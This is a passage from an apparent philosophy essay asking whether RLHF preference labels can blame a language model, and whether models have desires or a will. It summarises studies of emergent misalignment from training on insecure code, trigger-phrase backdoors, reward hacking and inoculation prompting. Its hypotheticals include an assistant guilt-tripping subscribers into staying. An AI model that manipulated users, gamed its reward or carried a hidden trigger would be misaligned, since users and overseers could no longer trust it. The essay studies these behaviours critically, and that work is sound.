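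The guideline is about automated graders in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't settle what a developer should show people who label answers for other purposes. But if those labels also trained the model, the same concern would presumably apply.

### When the same code teaches different things

The most striking evidence of how far training on particular answers can change a model's other behaviour comes from experiments that trained models to write bad code.

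In 2025, Betley and colleagues named one such effect *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, describes how they trained well-behaved models on answers containing code with security flaws that an attacker could exploit. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and disturbing answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that specialises in code.

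The researchers didn't find the same effect when they trained models on secure code or, more surprisingly, on insecure code presented as educational. A programmer who secretly gives a customer code that attackers can exploit shows the customer ill will, while one who gives similar code to a teacher to show students what to avoid is being helpful. The code may be equally unsafe in both cases, but training on it had different results.

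This resembles Kant's example, except that the training examples stated the purpose that changed the results, so the model had access to it. Nobody compared two models that had received the same examples but privately had different reasons for writing the code. The experiment suggests that training can respond to the will a text appears to express, but it doesn't show whether training can respond to a will that leaves no trace in the text.

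Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used a similar idea to control what a model learns. They trained the model on examples with an added instruction that asked for the trait they wanted to avoid, then tested it without the instruction. They called this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on short mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. It began to use Spanish and capitals even in conversations unrelated to mathematics. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish in the test, though it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was instead to capitalise everything, the model used Spanish but almost no capitals.

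The method also worked when the two traits occurred in different examples. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers that was half Spanish and half French, and afterwards it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they put the instruction about Spanish in front of the Spanish half only, the model learned to answer in French and never answered in Spanish.

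Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment, with three sets of training examples. One contained insecure code, and another contained reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task's grading. The third contained only harmless but unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this third set still made the model more likely to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but training on popular tastes did not.

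In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples substantially reduced the misaligned answers the models gave once the researchers removed the instruction. The models still learned the narrow behavior in the examples, so a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. These models did about as well as the other trained models on tests of following instructions.

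The researchers tested whether any extra instruction would work. One saying that the assistant's code often contained "a subtle error of some sort" worked, but a similar one saying only that the assistant wrote code for users did not. They also trained a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code that followed a trigger phrase and 6,000 pieces of secure code without the phrase. This model gave misaligned answers when the phrase appeared. An instruction describing the assistant as evil had much less effect than one saying it was evil only when the user's message contained something unusual. To work well, the instruction had to describe what was happening in the examples. Human excuses also have to fit what happened, so "He was pushed" may excuse someone who treads on your foot but not someone who takes your wallet.

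### Why an instruction makes a difference

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculated example is less surprising to the model, so training on it puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Training on examples penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the target text. Suppose the target answer begins in Spanish. If the model gives that a 1% probability, the penalty is about 4.6. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the penalty is about 0.1. Training then has little left to correct, and the model could keep its usual preference for English when the instruction is absent.

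The researchers tested this by training a smaller model to write in capitals when a prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when a prompt called it Bob. An instruction that relied on these invented associations could serve as an inoculation only after the model had learned them. This supports the idea that the instruction works by leading the model to expect the trait.

For emergent misalignment, they offer a further explanation that resembles Strawson's account of excuses. They hypothesize that a model trained on insecure code "perceives" (their quotation marks) malign intent in the examples and moves away from its usual helpful character. An instruction saying that the assistant is malicious would account for that intent, so the model's general character wouldn't have to change. They think the educational setting in the earlier study also worked as a kind of inoculation.

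The hypothesis fits the insecure code well, but it is harder to see malice in enjoying an out-of-tune recorder. Perhaps the model learned from those examples to give whatever answer people would find strange or unpleasant. The instruction about malice helped there too, which is some evidence for the researchers' explanation, but an instruction to be evil may make many kinds of odd answers less surprising.

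The method also doesn't entirely remove what the model learned. When the researchers gave inoculated models the instruction "You write insecure code", some of the broad misalignment could return, even though that instruction had not appeared in the training examples and didn't ask for malicious answers in general. They found similar patterns in models trained on educational insecure code, and could not fully explain them. So what looks like a change in character may partly be a change in when a bad disposition appears. The comparison with Kant's shopkeeper applies here too, because a model that gives good answers under ordinary instructions may give bad ones under slightly different instructions.

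### From copied examples to preference labels

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. No rater compared completions, and no reward model scored them. A stated purpose might have a smaller or larger effect when a model learns from scores on its own answers, so the results can't be applied directly to RLHF.

Less dramatic evidence also comes from preference training itself. Glaese and colleagues found that training made Sparrow better at following their rules but could also amplify unfair differences in how it treated social groups. They distinguish harms visible in a single answer from harms that appear only across many answers. An assistant that describes nearly every engineer as a man is biased, but a rater who sees only one conversation can't tell, because there may be nothing wrong with that one answer. Training on judgments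 of individual conversations had therefore changed a pattern across conversations that none of those judgments assessed.

Bai and colleagues also found effects outside the comparisons they collected. After RLHF, their larger models did better on most standard tests of language ability, while smaller ones often did worse. The models also expressed more positive sentiment towards all the groups in a test of bias, although the bias did not disappear. They became more truthful on another test, and larger models improved more. The gain in truthfulness is less surprising because Anthropic had asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest answer.

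Training can also move a model away from what raters wanted. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on the scores of one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two reward models roughly agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave the answers higher scores than the other did, so some of the policy's improvement on the training score had little to do with what the raters as a group preferred.

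So the change a label produces in a model can differ from what the rater was judging. A rater might reject the line about heartbroken reporters only because it is badly written, and training on that choice could make the assistant less inclined to play on people's guilt in general. Another rater might reject the line to sincerely condemn the assistant's disregard for the subscriber, and training might only teach the assistant to avoid the word "heartbroken".

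## Whether a language model has a will that a label could judge

Nobody blames Travis's taxi for running over the man in the road, because a taxi can't care about anything. If a language model can't care either, a rater who says the model "didn't care about the customer" is mistaken or speaking figuratively. But if a model can care about people, or fail to care in the way that Travis did, the rater may be right.

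### A taxi that wants profit

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some machines are more like Travis than like his taxi. They imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximize profit. It has learned that following traffic rules usually serves this goal, but that breaking them can be quicker when nobody is watching. In the same dark lane, with equally distracted passengers, Tesber detects a man lying in the road. It infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. If Travis's indifference makes him blameworthy, anyone who excuses Tesber has to explain how the two cases differ.

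Altehenger and colleagues take their definition of blameworthiness from Arpaly and Schroeder. On their definition, an agent is blameworthy for doing something if it did so because it wanted something wrong or bad, or because it lacked a desire for something right or good. The desires must be intrinsic, meaning the agent wants the thing for its own sake. They can also be partial, so a healthcare robot that relieved suffering because it wanted to would show some good will even if it had no other moral concerns. A combat drone that wanted only to kill people would show ill will.

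The argument that Tesber is blameworthy has three premises:

- An agent that acts badly because it lacks a desire for something good is blameworthy, at least in the attributability sense.
- An AI system can have intrinsic desires.
- An AI system's lack of a desire can explain what it does.

The last premise needs some defence, because everything lacks countless desires. Crops can fail because the rain didn't come. It would be odd to say they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved them. Altehenger and colleagues therefore require that the missing thing could easily have been there. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and it would then have stopped. A toddler or a rattlesnake could not easily have had such a desire, so lacking it doesn't count against them under the definition.

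This condition seems to suit language models, since a developer could have trained the same model on different labels. But suppose Travis has a rare brain disorder that makes him unable to care about strangers. Oddly, his lack of concern would then no longer count as explaining what he did, although he would seem just as ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues point out that many philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, which is hard to reconcile with the condition if a psychopath could not easily have been different. It also seems strange that a machine would be easier to blame than a person because it is easier to reprogram.

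### What it takes to want something

The most controversial premise is that AI systems can have desires. Altehenger and colleagues test it against four theories of desire and conclude that there are good reasons to accept it, or at least to take it seriously. The table also shows how each theory might apply to a chatbot that is no longer in training.

| Theory | To want something is | Can Tesber want profit? | Can a chatbot want users' approval after training? |
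|---|---|---|---|
| Standard functionalist | To be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about | Yes | Perhaps, if it has beliefs and adapts its answers to win approval |
| Teleofunctional | To have a state whose function is to cause such actions | Yes, since design or learning can supply the function | Perhaps, if training supplied the function |
| Reward | To have a learning system in which representing the thing makes a positive learning signal more likely | Yes, if it learns from rewards | Doubtful, since no signal now changes it |
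| Phenomenological | To be disposed to feel pleasure on coming to believe that it has happened | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |

A functionalist might object that Tesber has no real beliefs because it can't put them into words. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this standard would also deny beliefs to babies, most animals and some people with severe aphasia, a disorder that impairs language. The worry about a language model is the opposite, that it is good with words but may have nothing else that beliefs require.

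According to the phenomenological theory, a machine without feelings has no desires. Altehenger and colleagues reply that scientists haven't settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that a machine has feelings. That is a fair reply to the claim that machines can't have desires, but it gives a rater no reason to think that a particular chatbot has any.

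Some philosophers look for a system's regard for others in how it weighs mistakes. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups, not on the outcomes for those groups. They find this concern in the decision-maker's utility function, which assigns values to possible results. They think some algorithms can show so little concern for a group that resentment is appropriate.

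Suppose a bank's algorithm assigns a loss of 1 to an unpaid loan and a loss of c to refusing someone who would have repaid. If p is the probability that an applicant will repay, approving the loan has an expected loss of 1 − p and refusing it has an expected loss of pc. The algorithm should therefore approve when p is greater than 1/(1 + c). If c is 1 for one group and 0.5 for another, the algorithm treats a mistaken refusal as half as bad for the second group, so applicants from that group need about a 67% chance of repaying, while those from the first need 50%.

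The applicants have something to resent, though it may be the attitude toward them of whoever chose the algorithm's numbers. A chatbot is harder to assess than this algorithm because developers don't write down how much weight it should give to a customer's ruined phone. Researchers could try to estimate that weight from the chatbot's answers to many customers, but a rater can't estimate it from two completions.

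On one stricter Strawsonian approach, a machine belongs to the moral community only if it has the capacities that membership ordinarily requires, including the capacity to feel resentment and gratitude and to recognise them in others as demands for goodwill. A perfect imitation of these capacities would not be enough. We might credit a machine with them only when nothing else explained its behaviour, as some researchers do with octopuses. Chatbots would rarely pass this test, because they learn from so much human writing that imitation can explain nearly everything they say about their feelings.

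### Labels that help make a will

Arpaly and Schroeder, whose definition of blameworthiness the argument uses, hold the reward theory of desire. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate it with Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes a learning signal in his brain more likely, and the signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own. On this theory, Louis has an intrinsic desire for people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles in this way.

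RLHF has similar parts. The newspaper's assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the answer more likely if the score is higher than expected. In a simple version, the learning signal is the score minus the expected score. Suppose the reminder about saved articles scores 2, the line about heartbroken reporters scores 1, and the assistant writes each half the time. The expected score is 1.5, so the signal is +0.5 for the reminder and −0.5 for the line about reporters. Once the assistant writes only reminders, the expected score is 2 and the signal is zero. This is consistent with the theory, in which Ella's smile teaches Louis something only if it is at least slightly unexpected, and he can go on wanting smiles after he has learned to dance.

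It is less clear what the assistant would want. Altehenger and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that learns from a player's feedback. Its designers built it to maximize the player's enjoyment, but on the reward theory, it desires positive feedback. By the same reasoning, the newspaper's assistant would want its answers to score well, which is different from wanting the subscriber to keep her articles. Like Kant's profit-seeking shopkeeper, it would not show good will through its helpful reminders, but if guilt trips scored better, using them could show that it lacked good will. On the reward theory, then, an assistant trained this way could earn blame more easily than praise.

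The theory also implies that preference labels help to make the will that they supposedly judge, because they determine which answers the reward model scores highly. This needn't be circular, since a parent can likewise scold a child for spite partly to make the child kinder. But a label can judge only a will that existed when the model wrote the answer, so a rater couldn't be judging a desire that labels helped to produce until the second round of training.

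When training ends, the developer can remove the reward model and fix the chatbot's parameters. The chatbot then answers customers much as before, but nothing scores its answers or strengthens its habits. Suppose Louis suffered an injury that destroyed his learning system but left his dancing intact. On the reward theory, he would no longer want anyone to smile at him, even if he danced so well that everyone smiled. A finished chatbot seems to lack desires in the same way, though a desire may have shaped its habits during training.

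A defender could reply that the developer may only have paused training. People keep their desires while they sleep, so perhaps a chatbot keeps its desires while the reward model is idle. But then whether the chatbot wants anything would depend on whether the developer plans to resume training. The defender could instead say that the desire belongs to the whole training system, including the reward model. But raters don't usually mean the training system when they call an assistant pushy.

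Direct preference optimization makes the problem worse because it has no separate reward model, so the part of the process that responds to a good answer is arguably in the rater's head. Two chatbots could behave identically, so that a rater couldn't tell them apart by their answers, yet only one might ever have had a desire, because their developers used different algorithms.

Finished chatbots may still have desires, because the reward theory may be wrong. A teleofunctional theory fits them better, since on that theory a state can keep the function it acquired in training, just as a retired postman's bicycle is still for delivering letters. Altehenger and colleagues don't rely on the reward theory alone, and their examples are taxis and game agents rather than chatbots. But anyone who ascribes a will to a finished chatbot must either reject Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire or find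 something inside the chatbot that still does what the reward model did.

Altehenger and colleagues discuss a different objection from Hakli and Mäkelä, who argue that robots can't be responsible because engineers give them their goals, much as a manipulator might give a person bad values. Altehenger and colleagues answer that a history of manipulation may make it unfair to punish someone, but doesn't make the person any less ruthless. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis indifferent to strangers, he would still be indifferent. This seems right about attributability, but it doesn't settle who is in a good position to complain. A father who taught his son to lie may be correct when he calls him a liar, but the son can fairly reply that he learned it from his father. A developer whose labels rewarded guilt trips would be in a similar position to the father.

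### What the sceptics deny

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have states that are about anything in the way desires are. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is only malfunctioning, because its reading has meaning only for us. Keshet argues that a model's words are like that reading. He also holds that responsible agents must be able to treat their actions as their own and to stand by them or disown them. Drawing words at random makes a model less predictable without making it the author of what it writes. Keshet extends this to models that write out their reasoning, because they choose among lines of reasoning by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognising any of them as reasons.

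Keshet therefore rejects the premise that AI systems can have intrinsic desires, and he requires more of a responsible agent than Altehenger and colleagues do. His point about authorship is a good objection to the view that randomness gives a model free will, but his case against desires is weaker. Functionalists think that a state counts as a desire because of what it does, and he replies mainly that doing the same job is not enough. He also describes training as learning to predict the next word and says that sampling plays no part in it. That is true of a model's first stage of training but not of RLHF, in which the model samples its own answers and changes according to their scores. This doesn't show that the model's words mean anything to it, but a defender of machine desires would most want to rely on this part of training.

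Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms have no desires and no quality of will because they lack sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences, and Véliz argues that algorithms are like zombies in a functional sense. On this view, something that has never suffered can't really understand what is wrong with causing suffering.

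This is plausible about understanding. A person born unable to feel physical pain can grasp that burning someone is wrong, but they have been lonely, frightened and disappointed, and can reason from those experiences. A machine without feelings would have no such experiences to reason from. But Véliz's conclusion that such a machine has no desires depends on the phenomenological theory or something like it. Altehenger and colleagues reject this requirement, and a functionalist would say that Tesber's indifference to the man in the road is real even if Tesber feels nothing. The man is in the same danger whether or not Tesber feels anything, though that alone doesn't make the indifference a defect of will.

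Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) applies Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to current AI systems and concludes that they are exempt from all of them. They aren't responsible in the attributability sense because they don't care about anything, and any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. They aren't answerable because they can give technical explanations but not justifications. And they aren't accountable because they can't weigh other people's interests or take their perspective.

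Tollon wrote before ChatGPT, and the claim that AI systems can offer only technical explanations no longer holds. If someone asks a chatbot today why it told a subscriber about her saved articles, it can give a justification that mentions her interests. It may have made up the justification afterwards, so the answer doesn't prove that her interests guided it. Tollon's central premise, that AI systems care about nothing, depends less on the technology of the time. Altehenger and colleagues reject it because they equate caring about something with intrinsically desiring it. Someone who thinks that caring also involves being pleased, worried or disappointed can agree that Tesber pursues profit and still deny that it cares about profit.

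Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models do not undertake commitments, and that greater capability would not change this. In his view, undertaking a commitment means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge you and make you bear the consequences. When a person talks to a language model, only the person does this, by deciding whether the answer is correct and being accountable for using it. No behaviour could show that a model had commitments, because having them depends on its place in the practice and not on its abilities. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a place.

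If every kind of blame required such a place, the argument that Tesber is blameworthy would fail at its first premise. But the requirement seems too strong for blame in the attributability sense. A castaway who torments the animals on his island is cruel even though nobody can challenge or punish him. A defender of Fenoglio could say that the practice still matters because the castaway presumably learned what cruelty is from other people, but the castaway is still cruel after he leaves the practice.

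### Conformity and commitment

Even people who agree that machines can have goals may refuse to praise a machine for behaving well. A student who copies the right answers from a neighbour matches the answer key without knowing the subject. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, likewise holds that complying with a norm earns no praise unless the agent is committed to it. If this is right, a rater may be correct to prefer an answer for its honesty even though the model deserves no credit for it.

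However, Fleig-Goldstein doesn't conclude that language models lack commitments. He thinks researchers won't be able to read beliefs and desires off a model's internal activity for the foreseeable future, so he proposes a behavioural test. On this test, an agent is committed to a goal to the extent that it keeps pursuing it as well as it can when circumstances change, switching strategies when the old one stops working. For example, one vegan eats meat when a restaurant serves nothing else, while another holds out until she is starving on a desert island. Both are committed, but the second vegan's commitment survives in more circumstances.

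By this test, Fleig-Goldstein sees signs of a genuine but limited commitment to rational norms in some models. For example, GPT-3 would often agree with a user who insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, but GPT-4 stuck to the right answer. He also describes image generators that were asked for a room without an elephant, drew one with an elephant, apologised, and drew another elephant. He doubts that a system that can't correct such an error has the relevant commitment.

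The test is useful, but it may measure reliability rather than commitment. A lock that changed its strategy to defeat each new burglar would be more reliable, but it would not obviously be committed to protecting the house. Fleig-Goldstein would reply that a system that adapted well enough would have everything we mean by a commitment. He also accepts that a system can be committed to any goal, including a bad one, so passing the test would not show that its will is good, only that it is firm.

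On either view, a preference label records that an answer conformed to a standard once. To learn whether the newspaper's assistant was committed to treating subscribers fairly, a developer would have to make fairness harder, perhaps by telling the assistant that the paper will close unless more readers stay, and see how long its good behaviour lasted.

### The network and the character

Even if a chatbot had a will, it would be unclear whether that will belonged to the network, meaning the whole set of trained parameters, or to the assistant, the character portrayed in the network's answers.

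In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits its answers. But if the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one.

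The chatbot may not have settled on a motive either. Suppose the subscriber asks the newspaper's assistant why it brought up the heartbroken reporters. It might say in one reply that it wanted her to stay, and in another that it thought she would like to know how much the staff valued her. Both answers fit what it had written. We usually assume that a person had some motive even if he is unsure what it was, but a chatbot may have had none. A model that writes out its reasoning first could settle on a motive there, though, just as it could settle on an object.

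If the assistant is only a character, calling it callous is a little like calling Iago malicious. The judgment is true in the play, but nobody should be angry with the actor. *Rage Against the Machine*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams on the Blog of the APA, describes similar reactions to machines. Williams finds ChatGPT's ability to sound truthful disturbing, much as a con artist can be. Williams thinks the chatbot expresses patterns of good will, ill will or indifference even if none of them is really there, and that our reactions to it may resemble how we appraise art and video games. Williams argues that these reactions go further than Strawson's objective attitude but don't treat the machine as responsible. A rater who reacts this way is giving the appearance reading, and can be right about the character without being right about any real will.

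The comparison with Iago has limits. An assistant connected to a newspaper's systems can cancel a real person's subscription, whereas Iago acts only within the play. An actor also has a will of his own behind the role, and it is doubtful whether a network has one. The character does seem to correspond to something in the network. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic identified directions in language models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy, and they could strengthen or weaken a trait by shifting the activity along its direction. Research published in January 2026 described a similar direction for how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. If a trait is a lasting state that causes certain answers, a functionalist has some reason to ascribe it to something real. But a state can cause malicious-sounding answers without being a desire to harm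 anyone, and an actor's brain presumably also changes when he plays a villain.

If a will belongs to the character, preference training is a natural source for it, since developers use labels largely to shape how the assistant behaves. This view would also weaken the objection that a label can't compare wills when one model wrote both answers. The same network might write the reminder as a considerate assistant and the guilt trip as a pushy salesman, and the rater would then be comparing two characters. But the developer's assistant would be hard to blame for the guilt trip, because another character had briefly replaced it. The rater also sees only a few sentences from each character, which is little evidence that either has a settled attitude.

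### Which labels could be blame

Altehenger and colleagues defend only one kind of blame for machines, attributability blame. It combines a negative moral appraisal of the agent with disapproval of what it did, and it doesn't require resentment. The table applies this idea to several things a rater might record about the newspaper's second answer.

| What the rater records | Could it be blame without resentment? |
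|---|---|
| The first answer is better, with no comment | Only if the rater also appraised the agent, which the label doesn't show |
| "It puts the steps in the wrong order" | No, this criticises the text |
| "This would make people feel bad about leaving" | No, this describes an effect |
| "It sounds like a guilt trip" | No, this describes how the text sounds |
| "Yes" to the question "Does this answer show contempt?" | Yes, if the rater means that something really felt contempt, and disapproves |
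| "It doesn't care whether she has a reason to stay" | Yes, if the rater means this literally and as a criticism |

Both parts of this blame matter, because a rater can have either one without the other. When Anthropic asked raters to provoke bad behaviour and choose the more harmful answer, a rater could have thought the model callous and been pleased to find a good example. That rater would have appraised the model negatively without disapproving of what it wrote, at least at that moment. A rater can also disapprove of an answer without appraising the model, as someone might disapprove of a billboard without thinking about who put it up.

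When the grader is also a language model, the same questions apply to it as to the assistant. The grader can write that an answer shows a callous disregard for the subscriber, but this is blame only if the grader can disapprove of something. Anyone who thinks that no language model has attitudes must therefore deny both that the assistant was callous and that the grader blamed it. A functionalist might accept both, but would then have to allow that one copy of a model can blame another for an answer it might have written itself.

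Altehenger and colleagues argue that blame of this kind can be useful even when its target is a machine. People can use it to protest against what happened, signal their values, and start a conversation about whether the conduct was wrong. A bare preference label does little of this because it doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected answer. But if a rater comments that the assistant has no respect for people who want to leave, the newspaper's staff may start to discuss how they treat departing readers, whether or not the assistant is capable of respect.

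They also consider the objection that if blaming machines is useful, it hardly matters whether machines are blameworthy. They answer that blame can be justified overall and still be unfitting, just as it may be wise to laugh at your manager's joke even if it isn't funny. Similarly, a developer may have good reason to want raters to write "callous" beside certain answers, since the word could be a quick and reliable way to find guilt trips. But if the rater meant it literally and nothing behind the answer was able to care, the comment would still be false.
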